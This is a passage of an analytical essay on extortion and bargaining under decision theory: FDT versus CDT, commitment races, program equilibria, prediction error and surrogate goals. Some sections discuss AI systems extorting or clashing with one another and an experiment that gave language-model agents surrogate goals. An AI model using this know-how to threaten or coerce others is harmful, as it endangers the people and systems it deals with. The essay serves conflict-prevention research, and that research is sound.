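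Gibbard gives the example of a man who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He is good at arithmetic, so he can say "if I'm going to mark $130, then $130 is the right answer". But he would be foolish to mark $130 because he prefers it to $125. Marking it wouldn't change the sum, and he would get nothing.

The Countess makes this mistake if she reasons "if I refuse, the Baron will have foreseen it, so I'm safe" about a Baron who never considered her policy. Fiona also relies on the second kind of "if" in mechanical blackmail, but defenders of FDT would say she is entitled to it because the blackmailer's forecast depends on her decision procedure. The Countess cannot use that defense against a Baron who would have bound himself whether or not she would refuse.

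### Stones and boulders

A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling toward the car, because the boulder isn't making a threat and a policy of driving on can't deter it. But if targets yield to anything that can't respond to them, extorters gain by making themselves unable to respond. The crime boss did this when he had himself hypnotized. A company does it on a small scale when it sends unhappy customers to a clerk who can't give refunds.

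A commenter on the online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. The rock can't respond to the refusal, but someone considering becoming a rock can foresee it and decide not to. On this view, the target should ask whether the boulder would still be coming if everyone knew that targets like her never swerve. A natural boulder would still come, and a landlord would still warn that he will evict a tenant who stops paying, because he would rather have one who pays. But if the boss had himself hypnotized because he expected mayors to pay, he would not have done so had he known that they always refuse, even if he never thought about this mayor in particular.

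It is harder to say whether the Countess could tell a natural boulder from an extorter who has turned himself into one, because the extorter will want to look natural. The commenter thinks this disguise will stop working if most of the rocks that people meet turn out to be former extorters, because people will then suspect every rock and refuse them all.

That seems right, but only once the suspicion is very strong. Suppose that the Countess loses 10 by giving way and 100 by standing firm, and that for every natural boulder she could meet *m* disguised extorters, all of whom would stay away if her policy were to stand firm. For each natural boulder, she then loses 10 + 10*m* if she always gives way and 100 if she always stands firm. Standing firm is therefore better only if *m* is greater than 9, meaning that disguised extorters would outnumber natural boulders by more than nine to one.

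A worse difficulty emerged a few days after the essay was published. Suppose a target generally refuses to give in to rocks, but makes an exception for any agent that became a rock before realizing that the target would make such an exception. The exception saves the target from disaster when it meets one of these rocks, and it can't encourage agents to become rocks, because by definition they didn't know about it. But it also lets an agent win by becoming a rock, as long as the agent does so without knowing that this will work. Asking why the rock exists doesn't help, because the target's policy had nothing to do with it.

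One possible reply to the commenter is that even a much simpler agent might share some basic patterns of reasoning with the target, so her refusal could still be linked to how often such agents decide to become rocks. The essay's author first thought this was impossible but came to think it might be correct. Nobody in the exchange explains how a target could estimate the strength of the link.

### Programs that read each other

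If the Baron and the Countess both act through computer programs that can read each other, neither has to guess the other's policy. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of the program cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

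*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies what such conditional commitments can achieve in general. Conditional commitments can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. To avoid this, the model lets each player's commitment device respond to which device the other player has chosen, but not to what that device ends up doing. A newspaper could apply the same rule by printing only advertisements that fix a price for every advertisement the rival might place.

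By the theorem, every finite two-player game has a set of devices that can support as an equilibrium every outcome that meets two conditions. First, the outcome must be feasible, meaning the players could reach it by some joint plan, which may include drawing lots. Second, each player must get at least what they could get with their best reply to the other player's most damaging strategy.

In the Countess's game, the Baron can hurt her most by revealing the affair. Her best reply is to refuse, which leaves her at −100. She can hurt him most by refusing, and his best reply is silence, which leaves him at 0. Every feasible outcome that gives him at least 0 and her at least −100 therefore qualifies. That includes both the one where she pays and the one where he leaves her alone, and simple programs can support either.

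| Outcome | Baron's program | Countess's program | Baron, Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Stays silent if hers is the paying program, otherwise reveals | Pays if his is the extorting program, otherwise refuses | 10, −10 |
| No extortion | Always stays silent | Always refuses | 0, 0 |

In the first row, a Countess who switches to another program gets at best −100 instead of −10, and a Baron who switches gets at best 0 instead of 10. In the second row, too, neither can gain by switching. The theorem also allows stranger equilibria, such as one in which the Countess always pays and the Baron still exposes her one time in ten, which leaves him with 0 on average and her with −20.

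Kalai and colleagues let every player decline to commit, but this doesn't protect the Countess, because the extorting program also reveals the affair if it finds no program. They acknowledge that with so many equilibria, players need a lot of coordination to reach any particular one. In their example, a buyer and a seller in a real estate office full of contracts can talk until they agree to sign the same one. The Baron and the Countess could talk too, but he wants the first row of the table and she wants the second.

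Greater openness still has benefits. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its military strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country may keep its strength secret and end up fighting. If the country can commit to open up only to a rival that has committed not to exploit what it learns, the two can reach a peaceful settlement. This removes one cause of conflict, but Di Giovanni and Clifton prove another folk theorem for these games, so many equilibria remain possible.

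Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, goes further, proving that a suitable protocol for making commitments can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. This would rule out the outcome where the Baron exposes the Countess and both lose 100. But it wouldn't rule out extortion, since moving from 10, −10 to 0, 0 would leave the Baron 10 worse off. Both outcomes are efficient, and the dispute is over which the players should get.

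Reading the other program doesn't guarantee understanding it in time, either. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian girls' game in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Each robot can see the other's program. A robot that could predict the other's move in time would always win. They can't both always win, so at least one of them must fail to predict the other in time, even though it can see the whole program.

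### What might break the tie

If neither side can claim the right to go first, other differences between them may decide who gives way. The most obvious is how much each would lose if the threat were carried out. A Baron who ignores the Countess's policy gains on average if he thinks the chance that she will refuse is below C/(C + K). With K at 100, that is 1 in 11. If he would lose 1,000 from exposure, the chance has to be below about 1%, but if he would lose only 1, he can threaten her even when he is 90% sure that she will refuse. The Countess's limit is C/H, so she can tolerate fewer reckless Barons as the harm grows. The symmetry is therefore closest when K and H are similar, as in the running example. An extorter who can do great harm at little loss to himself has an advantage, and his target can't assume that he will back down.

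Targets may also be able to protect one another. A Baron might be unable to tell twenty potential targets apart and have to bind himself against all of them or none. If two are refusers, he gains 180 from the other eighteen and loses 200 on the two refusers, so he does better to leave all twenty alone. But extorters can also cooperate, for example by sharing lists of people who have paid.

Agents who adapt to what others have done may also tend to last longer than updateless ones. Soto points out that an updateless agent stakes a great deal on its prior being right, and compares it to a gambler who maximizes expected wealth and goes broke sooner than one who bets more cautiously. But adaptive agents might lose most of what they have to extorters, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger.

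People could also change how they make commitments. One proposal is a compulsory waiting period. A public registry records when each commitment arrives, and its maker can withdraw it until the period ends, when it becomes binding. Suppose the Baron registers his threat on Monday and the Countess, without having seen it, registers her refusal on Tuesday. Both then learn of the clash while they can still withdraw. The rules let the later party make its final decision depend on the earlier party's, but not the reverse, so the Countess can safely say that she will withdraw if the Baron doesn't.

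This prevents the worst outcome, but it gives the Baron his 10. If she had registered her refusal on Sunday, he would have had a reason to withdraw instead. A registry therefore helps targets who announce a general policy of refusal before anyone threatens them, although extorters could try to register general threats even earlier. It also works only if nobody can make a believable commitment anywhere else, so the city would have to close down the hypnotist.

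Rules under which commitments make no difference would be better still. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game with this property "Stackelberg resilient". They show that one can check for it efficiently in two-player games where both players see every move, but that checking is intractable in general.

A more modest aim is to make clashes less destructive without deciding who should win them. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) concerns changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, the Baron and the Countess might agree that if he has committed to his threat and she has committed to refusing, he will reveal a lesser scandal that leaves each of them worse off by 20 instead of 100. They can agree to this without conceding who should give way or agreeing on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR),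 which studies conflict between AI systems, considers this an unusually robust way to prevent disasters.

But making a clash less harmful also makes the Baron more willing to risk one. With K at 20, he gains on average from threatening her if he thinks the chance of refusal is below 1 in 3, up from 1 in 11. The agreement is safe for her only if he keeps to the policy he would have followed without it. DiGiovanni notes that a promise to do so is hard to verify, because it concerns what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that although everyone gains if all parties adopt the same improvement, each may prefer a different one. Some may also have locked themselves into commitments that rule out a shared improvement.

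### Could more capable agents avoid the race?

The 2025 essay's original argument was that advanced AI systems would not need to rush to commit. An agent loses its advantage when it learns what the other side has committed to, so it can take as long as it likes over its own commitment, provided it doesn't look at the other side's. Each side should also expect the other to do the same, and so choose demands that are likely to be compatible.

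The essay applies this to two agents dividing a pie. Suppose each demands 51% and commits to destroying whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers more, but the process settles with each side holding 47%, so a small disagreement destroys 6% of the pie. The extra punishment discourages greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a pushover, and would do no worse than a modest agent if it was wrong.

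The result depends on the overlap being small. If both sides demanded 60% and used the same kind of schedule, each would get 20%. If both demanded two-thirds, nothing would be left. The essay assumes that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this. Soon after publishing it, the author became less sure of the solution but still gave it a 75% chance of working. After discovering the problem with accidental rocks, the author claimed only that the solution could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

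The scheme also suits bargaining better than extortion. Two agents who both want a pie can each aim for about half of it, but the Countess doesn't consider paying 5 a fair compromise between paying 10 and being left alone. If she will pay 5 to a Baron who has committed himself, he has a reason to commit himself.

Soto questions the more general assumption that enough intelligence will solve the problem. As a program gets better at the board game Go, humans become easier for it to beat, but a copy of itself does not, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks reaching an efficient agreement is more like playing the copy, since agents that are better at finding ways to cooperate are also better at finding ways to take a little more than their share.

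## How accurately must the threatener predict the target?

An updateless Countess gains from refusing only if the Baron bases his threats on a forecast of what she would do. A perfect forecaster would never threaten her. A real one sometimes threatens people who won't pay, which makes refusing a worse policy, and sometimes spares people who would have paid, which makes paying less harmful. Anyone choosing a policy has to allow for both errors.

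Let *a* be the probability that the Baron threatens someone whose policy is to pay, and *e* the probability that he threatens someone whose policy is to refuse. Assume that he always carries out a threat that fails. Paying then costs *a*C on average, and refusing costs *e*H. Refusing is the better policy when *e*H is less than *a*C, or in other words when

*e*/*a* < C/H.

In the Countess's game, C/H is 10%. When the only danger was a few Barons who bound themselves without looking, every payer received a threat, so *a* was 1 and refusal was worthwhile as long as *e* was below 10%. If the Baron overlooks half of the payers, *e* has to be below 5%. A Baron who threatens 50% of payers and 8% of refusers is telling them apart fairly well, but a payer loses 5 on average and a refuser loses 8. Refusal is worthwhile only if he threatens payers more than ten times as often as refusers.

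### Mechanical blackmail with errors

In mechanical blackmail, the demand is $1,000 and the damage is $1,000,000, so C/H is 0.1%. At the 0.09% error rate that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, Fiona refuses because her expected loss is just $100 lower than if she paid.

They then write that Fiona pays if the chance of error is "0.011%". But by their own arithmetic, an error rate of 0.011% would cost a refuser only $110 on average, so she would have an even better reason to refuse than before. The figure should evidently be 0.11%, which makes the average loss $1,100.

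Being wrong about one refuser in a thousand is enough to cancel the advantage of refusing this blackmailer, though most people would call such a forecaster nearly infallible. If he could do a billion dollars of damage and still asked for $1,000, one error in a million would be enough. With a perfect predictor, the size of the harm made no difference because Fiona had no chance of suffering it if she refused. At any fixed error rate above zero, some harm is large enough to make paying the better policy, which is awkward for a rule of refusing every threat *whatever* the harm.

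Larger demands favor refusal. The same condition can be written as C > *e*H/*a*, so a threatener can get at most *e*H/*a* from an agent like Fiona. At an error rate of 0.09%, she would pay $899 but not $901. If the blackmailer halved his error rate, she would pay no more than $450. A better predictor can therefore extort less from her, and a perfect one can extort nothing. Carl, who follows CDT, would pay either of them almost the full $1,000,000. An extorter who understood Fiona might prefer not to look at her policy too closely. The Baron gained the same advantage earlier by ignoring the Countess's policy.

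### A thousand targets

So far we have treated *e* and *a* as fixed, but they depend on whom the threatener chooses to threaten. That choice depends on how much he loses when a threat fails and on how many people refuse.

Suppose the Baron has compromising letters about 1,000 people, of whom 800 would always pay and 200 would always refuse. (Mixed responses raise separate questions, so this example excludes them.) His forecasts are right 90% of the time for both types. He knows how many people of each type there are, and he binds himself to every threat he makes. As usual, C is 10 and H is 100.

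| Baron's forecast | Payers | Refusers | His total from threatening them if K = 100 | His total if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will pay | 720 | 20 | 5,200 | 7,180 |
| Will refuse | 80 | 180 | −17,200 | 620 |

If the Baron loses 100 each time he exposes someone, he threatens only the 740 people he expects to pay. A payer then has a 90% chance of losing 10, an average loss of 9. A refuser has a 10% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 10. Refusing is therefore slightly worse than paying, even though the Baron predicts well and each exposure hurts him as much as it hurts his target. At 91% accuracy, refusing would be slightly better.

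If exposing someone costs the Baron only 1, he gains by threatening everybody. Of the 260 people he expects to refuse, 80 (31%) would in fact pay, and he needs only 1 in 11 to pay to break even. Refusers now lose 100 each and payers lose 10. His forecasts are as accurate as before, but he has no reason to spare the people he expects to refuse unless his accuracy rises above about 97.6%.

Whether refusal will protect a target therefore depends on more than how well the extorter can predict her. An extorter who loses almost nothing by doing harm may understand that she will probably refuse, and still threaten her on the small chance that she won't.

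### Base rates

Many of the people the Baron predicts will refuse actually pay, because payers outnumber refusers four to one. When he mistakes 10% of the payers for refusers, he adds many people to a small group of actual refusers. The share of each type in the population, called the base rate, can matter as much as his accuracy.

If K stays at 1 and accuracy at 90%, but 600 of the 1,000 targets are refusers, the Baron expects refusal from 40 payers and 540 refusers. Threatening these 580 would gain him 400 and lose him 540, so he leaves them alone. A refuser's average loss therefore falls from 100 to 10, even though the Baron's forecasts are no more accurate than before.

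Better forecasts make it easier to see how the result of refusing depends on the number of refusers. At 95% accuracy, refusers lose 5 on average and payers lose 9.5, provided that the Baron spares the people he expects to refuse. With K at 1, he spares them only if refusers make up just over a third of the population. Below that level, refusers lose 100 each, so they have a strong reason to give up, and each one who does makes the others less safe. Above that level, payers have a reason to become refusers.

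When failed threats are costly, refusers can protect payers too. Suppose K is again 100, accuracy is 90%, and there are 500 payers and 500 refusers. If the Baron threatened everyone he expected to pay, he would collect 4,500 from 450 payers and lose 5,000 on 50 refusers, so he does better to threaten nobody. More generally, if K is at least as large as H and at least half of the targets are refusers, any Baron who profits overall must be choosing his targets well enough to make refusing the better policy. If he threatened refusers often enough to make refusal a mistake, his losses on them would exceed what he collected from the payers.

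### Threats sent to everyone

If an extorter threatens everyone on a list, *e* and *a* are both 1, so a policy of refusing is worse than a policy of paying whenever the demand is smaller than the harm.

It matters whether a threat is easy to send or easy to carry out. A million emails cost very little, but a sender with no letters to publish is bluffing, and a refuser loses nothing by deleting the message. The dangerous sender is one who can easily do the harm. If K is 1, he profits from threatening everyone as long as at least about one target in ten pays. If K is 0.01, he needs only about one in a thousand. One person's refusal makes almost no difference to him, and she bears the full harm.

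Fiona would pay such a sender if her decision affected only her own case, but FDT may recommend otherwise when many targets decide the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a vote in which ten agents can each spend $1,000 to reach the voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten go. Followers of FDT who know that the others reason as they do will vote, because each considers what would happen if their shared reasoning led them all to vote.

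The same argument applies to a list of 1,000 targets of whom 950 decide as Fiona does. If their shared procedure leads them to refuse and K is 1, the sender of a mass threat gains 500 from the other 50 and loses 950 on the refusers. If he can foresee this, he doesn't send it, and no one loses anything. He has to know roughly how many would refuse, but not which ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 decided like Fiona, their joint refusal wouldn't stop him, and they would do better to pay.

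### An evolutionary test

Simulations provide some evidence about imperfect prediction. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had agents compete in three games over many generations to see which decision theory would spread. None of the games involved extortion, but they show what followers of functional decision theory (FDT) can gain from partial knowledge of each other.

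The first was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents. A third always cooperated, a third always defected (as CDT recommends), and a third followed FDT. Two cooperators got 7 each, and two defectors got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Before playing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation they averaged 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators.

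After every 100 rounds, the program copied 1% of the agents, favoring high scorers, and removed 1%, mostly low scorers. It also gave one agent in a thousand a random new type, and FDT agents came to dominate. When Topper weakened the signal to 60% or less, the FDT agents could no longer rely on it, so they defected and spread no faster than the CDT agents. At about 65%, they eventually came to dominate, though that figure depends on the chosen payoffs.

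Base rates also mattered, because FDT agents applied Bayes' rule. If FDT agents were rare, even a signal of "FDT" probably came from another type of agent. When CDT agents started as about nine-tenths of the population, FDT still won eventually, but only because random changes of type kept adding FDT agents. Without those changes, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Cooperation took hold when the two groups were roughly equal in size.

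An FDT agent survives when it is rare because it defects like everyone else until cooperation becomes worthwhile. A person who always refuses can't adapt this way, so in a population of payers, with K at 1, she loses 100 every time. An FDT agent in her position would pay until refusers were common enough. FDT's success in this game therefore doesn't show that a policy of always refusing would spread.

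The second game was the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. FDT spread even faster here, against a predictor with 99% accuracy. Topper then ran the game six times with random payoffs and random accuracies above 50%. FDT quickly dominated in three of the runs, and the lowest accuracy among those was 68.9%. (In the third game, where players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.)

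Refusing extortion requires much better prediction than being trustworthy does. Topper concludes that people benefit from being trustworthy if others can judge trustworthiness modestly better than chance, which may well be true. In Topper's example, a driver will rescue a stranded traveler only if he believes her promise to pay him $1,000 in town, and being left in the desert would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. If he can tell whether she means it 70% of the time, a traveler who would keep the promise loses about $300,700 on average, while one who would break it loses $700,000, so keeping such promises is clearly the better policy.

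A blackmailer with the same 70% accuracy, $1,000 demand and $1,000,000 of harm would threaten 30% of refusers and 70% of payers. Refusers would lose $300,000 on average and payers $700, so refusing would cost over 400 times as much as paying.

The two cases differ in who risks the large loss. Both the honest and the dishonest traveler may be left in the desert, and accurate prediction makes this less likely for the honest one. In the blackmail case, someone who would pay never risks the $1,000,000. A larger possible loss therefore strengthens the case for keeping promises but weakens the case for refusing threats. Evidence that people can predict each other a little better than chance supports honesty, but gives very little support to refusing a blackmailer who makes a small demand and threatens a great harm.

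It is also hard to measure *e* and *a* in real life. Suppose a survey found that refusers receive a twentieth as many threats as payers. Extorters might be foreseeing their refusals, but people with few secrets may also find it easier to refuse, and extorters would leave them alone anyway. In that case, a person with many secrets wouldn't become safer by adopting the policy. The probabilities in the formula have to describe how threats depend on her policy, and Topper calls finding such dependencies in raw data the biggest open problem for FDT.

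### Can AI systems predict one another?

Topper's program sets how well the agents can predict each other. Experiments with language models give some idea of how well AI systems do this in practice.

Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, discusses agents whose interests partly agree and partly conflict, and who influence each other without communicating or having any other causal contact. Commenting on another researcher's experiment, Chan notes that some recent models reason as if similar agents will reach similar decisions, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. Cooperating with a *different* model takes further, possibly quite advanced, abilities. A model that just expects others to reason as it does may cooperate and be exploited, and Chan sees some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. A target makes a similar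 mistake if it refuses because it assumes, without checking, that the threatener has foreseen the refusal.

Direct tests of prediction have given uneven results. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), three models predicted an opponent's choices under the same prompting method. GPT-4.1 did much better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did reliably worse than chance. Yet Gemini's own choices were best fitted by a cognitive model in which a player allows for its influence on the opponent. A model can evidently act as though it understands an opponent and still predict that opponent badly. A threatener who predicted as Gemini did would threaten refusers more often than payers, and refusing him would be a mistake whenever he demanded less than the harm he threatened. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

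A forecaster who has learned how one model behaves can't assume that another will behave the same way. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos) analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found substantial differences among them. But a fixed rule of never paying may be easier to predict than most strategic behavior, because the response is always the same.

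Cuhel and colleagues also found that when another agent's choices were correlated with a model's own, the model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself. This fits the idea behind FDT that the link between two decisions matters more than whether the agents are identical. The finding doesn't show that an extorter's forecast would be linked to a target's decision in the same way.

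How well a threatener can predict a target also depends on what the target reveals. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well language models predict strategies when players submit programs that everyone can read. Commercial agents are seldom that transparent. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study bargaining with an unfamiliar agent whose underlying model, prompts and fixed rules are all hidden, and ask whether a few earlier interactions are enough to predict its next decision. An extorter may not have had any earlier interactions with a new target. If the target's rule against paying is in its hidden instructions, the rule can't deter the extorter until he learns of it, which may not happen until the target refuses him.

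## Must the target refuse every time to deter threats?

To deter a calculating Baron, the Countess only has to make threats unprofitable on average, and she can often do that while giving in most of the time. Suppose the Baron binds himself to a threat and she then pays with probability *q*. He gains C if she pays and loses K if she refuses, so his average result is *q*C − (1 − *q*)K. That is a loss whenever

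*q* < K/(C + K).

With C at 10 and K at 100, the threshold is 100/110, or about 91%. If the Countess pays 90% of the time, the Baron on average collects 9 and loses 10, so he does better to leave her alone. With K at 1, the threshold drops to about 9%.

Against a Baron who works this out, paying 90% of the time protects her as well as never paying, because he won't threaten her in either case. If a threat arrives anyway, perhaps from a Baron who misread her policy or never looked at it, she loses 19 on average by paying 90% of the time (9 in payments and 10 from exposure) and 100 by always refusing.

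| How often she pays | Baron's average if K = 100 | Baron's average if K = 1 | Her average loss once threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | −1 | 8.9 | 19 |
| 70% | −23 | 6.7 | 37 |
| 9% | −90.1 | −0.01 | 91.9 |
| Never | −100 | −1 | 100 |

When K is only 1, the Countess gains little from partial concession, since paying as often as she safely can saves her about 8 out of 100. In general, a Countess who concedes at the threshold loses C(H + K)/(C + K) each time an undeterred threat arrives. That loss is close to C if carrying out the threat would cost the Baron a great deal, and close to H if it would cost him almost nothing.

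A Countess who pays 90% of the time can also tolerate many more reckless Barons, the ones who bind themselves without looking, than one who always refuses. If 20% of Barons are reckless, she loses 3.8 on average, compared with 10 if she always pays and 20 if she always refuses. Paying 90% of the time is better than always paying until reckless Barons exceed about 53% of the total, while always refusing is better only until they exceed 10%.

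### Conceding by lottery

The same method works in Chicken. Suppose both drivers get 0 if both swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average. Now suppose one driver commits to going straight instead. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver averages 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than the coin toss gives when *p* is below about 97.1%.

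So she can swerve 97% of the time, and a driver who commits himself anyway will still do worse on average than if he had agreed to the coin toss. Against such a driver she averages about −4, compared with −100 if she never swerves. To deter him, she has to keep his average payoff below his fair share of 2. In the extortion game, the Countess has to keep the Baron's average below 0, because he gets nothing if he leaves her alone.

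Children in *planecrash* learn a version of this rule for sharing 12 jellychips. One child proposes a split, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. If the proposer keeps 7 and offers 5, the other child accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the proposer averages slightly less than the 6 chips from an even split. If the offer is 4, the probability is below 6/8 by a slightly larger margin, so the proposer averages even less.

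Refusing only some of the time would have helped the two AGIs that went to war over rival definitions of fairness. When one insisted on 67 units out of 100 and the other thought 50 was fair, the second could have accepted the remaining 33 just under 75% of the time. The first would have gained nothing by exaggerating its claim, and they would usually have reached a deal.

### When refusing every time is safer

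A lottery like this requires the target to know the threatener's payoffs. If the Countess thinks K is 100 but it is really 50, the true threshold is 83%. A policy of paying 90% of the time then earns the Baron 4 per threat, which encourages the extortion she meant to deter. Refusing too often hurts her only when an undeterred threat arrives, so she should base her policy on the lowest plausible K. If she has no idea what K is, she should refuse every time. She also has to lower the probability of paying as the demand rises. If K is 100 and the Baron demands 50, she can pay no more than two-thirds of the time.

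The Baron must also believe that the target will follow the lottery. If the draw comes up "refuse", she will want to draw again, because she would rather pay 10 than lose 100. She could tie her answer to a public lottery number drawn after the demand arrives, so that he can check it. Her past responses would be a poor substitute for this check. If she paid 95% of the time, threats would earn him 4.5 on average, and he would have to watch well over a hundred responses to reliably distinguish that policy from paying 90% of the time. A policy of never paying is much easier to check, since a single payment disproves it.

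Random refusal is also vulnerable to repeated demands. Suppose the Baron can ask twice before the letters go out, and the Countess makes a fresh draw each time. He then gets paid with probability 99% and gains 8.9 on average. She can prevent this by treating the first draw as final, but in ordinary bargaining that rule would also block honest second offers, such as one from a buyer whose other deal has fallen through.

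Even when everything works, a policy of paying 90% of the time leaves little room for error. The Baron expects to lose only 1 by making a threat, and if he thinks the target pays 92% of the time, he expects to gain 1.2. Paying 70% of the time gives her a wider margin, but she then expects to lose 37 if he threatens her anyway.

The lottery is unlikely to help many ransomware victims, since they rarely know the gang's finances and its K is probably close to zero. A government would also struggle to explain why it had drawn lots to decide which hostages to ransom. The lottery suits a target that faces a costly threat from a known opponent and can prove how it draws lots. It doesn't stop a Baron who ignores the target's policy in the hope that she will adapt to him, but it reduces the damage he causes.

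### Making the threat harmless

A target can also keep its concessions the same and change what happens when it refuses. To do this, it adopts a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what it really values. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

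In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. She makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. An extorter can now threaten to create the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he creates it, she is still alive.

Suppose the Countess likewise comes to dread the Baron burning his vineyard as much as she dreads exposure, and that burning it would cost him 100. He can threaten to burn it and expect the same result as if he had threatened to publish the letters. If she refuses and he burns it, she loses nothing she originally cared about. But she doesn't save any money, because she still pays as often as before.

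The Countess has to pay as often as before for the scheme to work. CLR calls a policy "concession-equivalent" if the target is as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener about the same. If the Countess refused more often because she knew the fire couldn't hurt her, the Baron would go back to the letters. If both threats would cost him exactly the same, he has no reason to prefer the vineyard, so she might choose one that would cost him 99 to burn.

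She may not know the Baron's costs that precisely. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that a threatener may have private information about which threat is cheaper. If the vineyard is secretly worth 120 to the Baron, he will threaten to publish the letters. She can allow for this by making the surrogate a more attractive target, but that also makes extortion more attractive.

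It is also hard to prove that the new goal is real. People usually show what they care about by spending effort on it, but a good surrogate goal shouldn't take effort when nobody is making threats. Baumann hopes designers could make an advanced AI system's goals visible to everyone. Few people could give themselves such a goal deliberately, although Baumann suggests strong reactions to flag burning might be a loose human parallel.

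*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a version for two sides. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both commissions demand it and send troops, the resulting war gives each country a payoff of −3. The countries therefore agree to let the commissions send only their leaders, and tell them to treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions face the same choices as before and should bargain the same way, but a clash now gives each country a payoff of 1.

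*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a different scheme, in which players choose symbolic moves and sell an outsider a promise to pay if those moves clash. The Baron and the Countess could agree that after a clash he will stay silent and each of them will pay the outsider 100. An outsider who thought a clash had a 1% chance would pay up to 2 for this promise, leaving each of them 1 better off. A clash would still cost each of them 100, so neither has a new reason to bargain harder. The scheme assumes that they can put a price on scandal and that neither makes any other commitment before the sale, since they could raise the amount the outsider would pay by making a clash more likely.

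### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equivalent threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn an equivalent amount of its own money instead.

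They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the goal. The second was fine-tuning (further training on examples) to make the model answer both kinds of threat alike. In the third, the model was asked to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and answer the translation. Each step ran in a separate conversation, so nothing in the last one showed that the threat was harmless. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step.

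Fine-tuning made the models' responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to check whether the new goal affected ordinary decisions. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The researchers favored the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

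In preliminary runs, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. This would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to get more varied behavior. In the same runs, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the final prompt had to tell them not to give in to pointless threats.

These results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The experiment shows that a model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. But the threats were scripted, so no threatener had to choose which threat to make, and the experiment doesn't test whether surrogate goals deflect threats.

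### What the threatener loses

Oesterheld and colleagues remark that a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, whereas a commitment never to give in does. Baumann calls such commitments "threatener-hostile" and worries that threateners might punish a target for making one by harming the target's original goals, though he doesn't consider this a decisive objection. But a surrogate goal leaves the threatener with as much reason to make threats as before. A Countess who always pays will keep receiving demands, with threats about the vineyard instead of the letters.

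She can combine a surrogate goal with the lottery. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for a later, more hostile commitment falls on the surrogate. Suppose she then pays 90% of the time, whichever threat she receives. A calculating Baron leaves her alone. If a Baron threatens the vineyard anyway, she loses 9 on average. If a Baron who has never heard of her new goal threatens to publish the letters, she loses 19 on average. If she always refused, she would lose 0 to the first Baron and 100 to the second, so always refusing would be better only if more than 90% of the undeterred threats were aimed at the vineyard.

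That comparison might tempt her to refuse more often once she expects threats about the vineyard, but the Baron would then have a reason to go back to threats about the letters.

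## What if the threatener gains from the harm or does not calculate?

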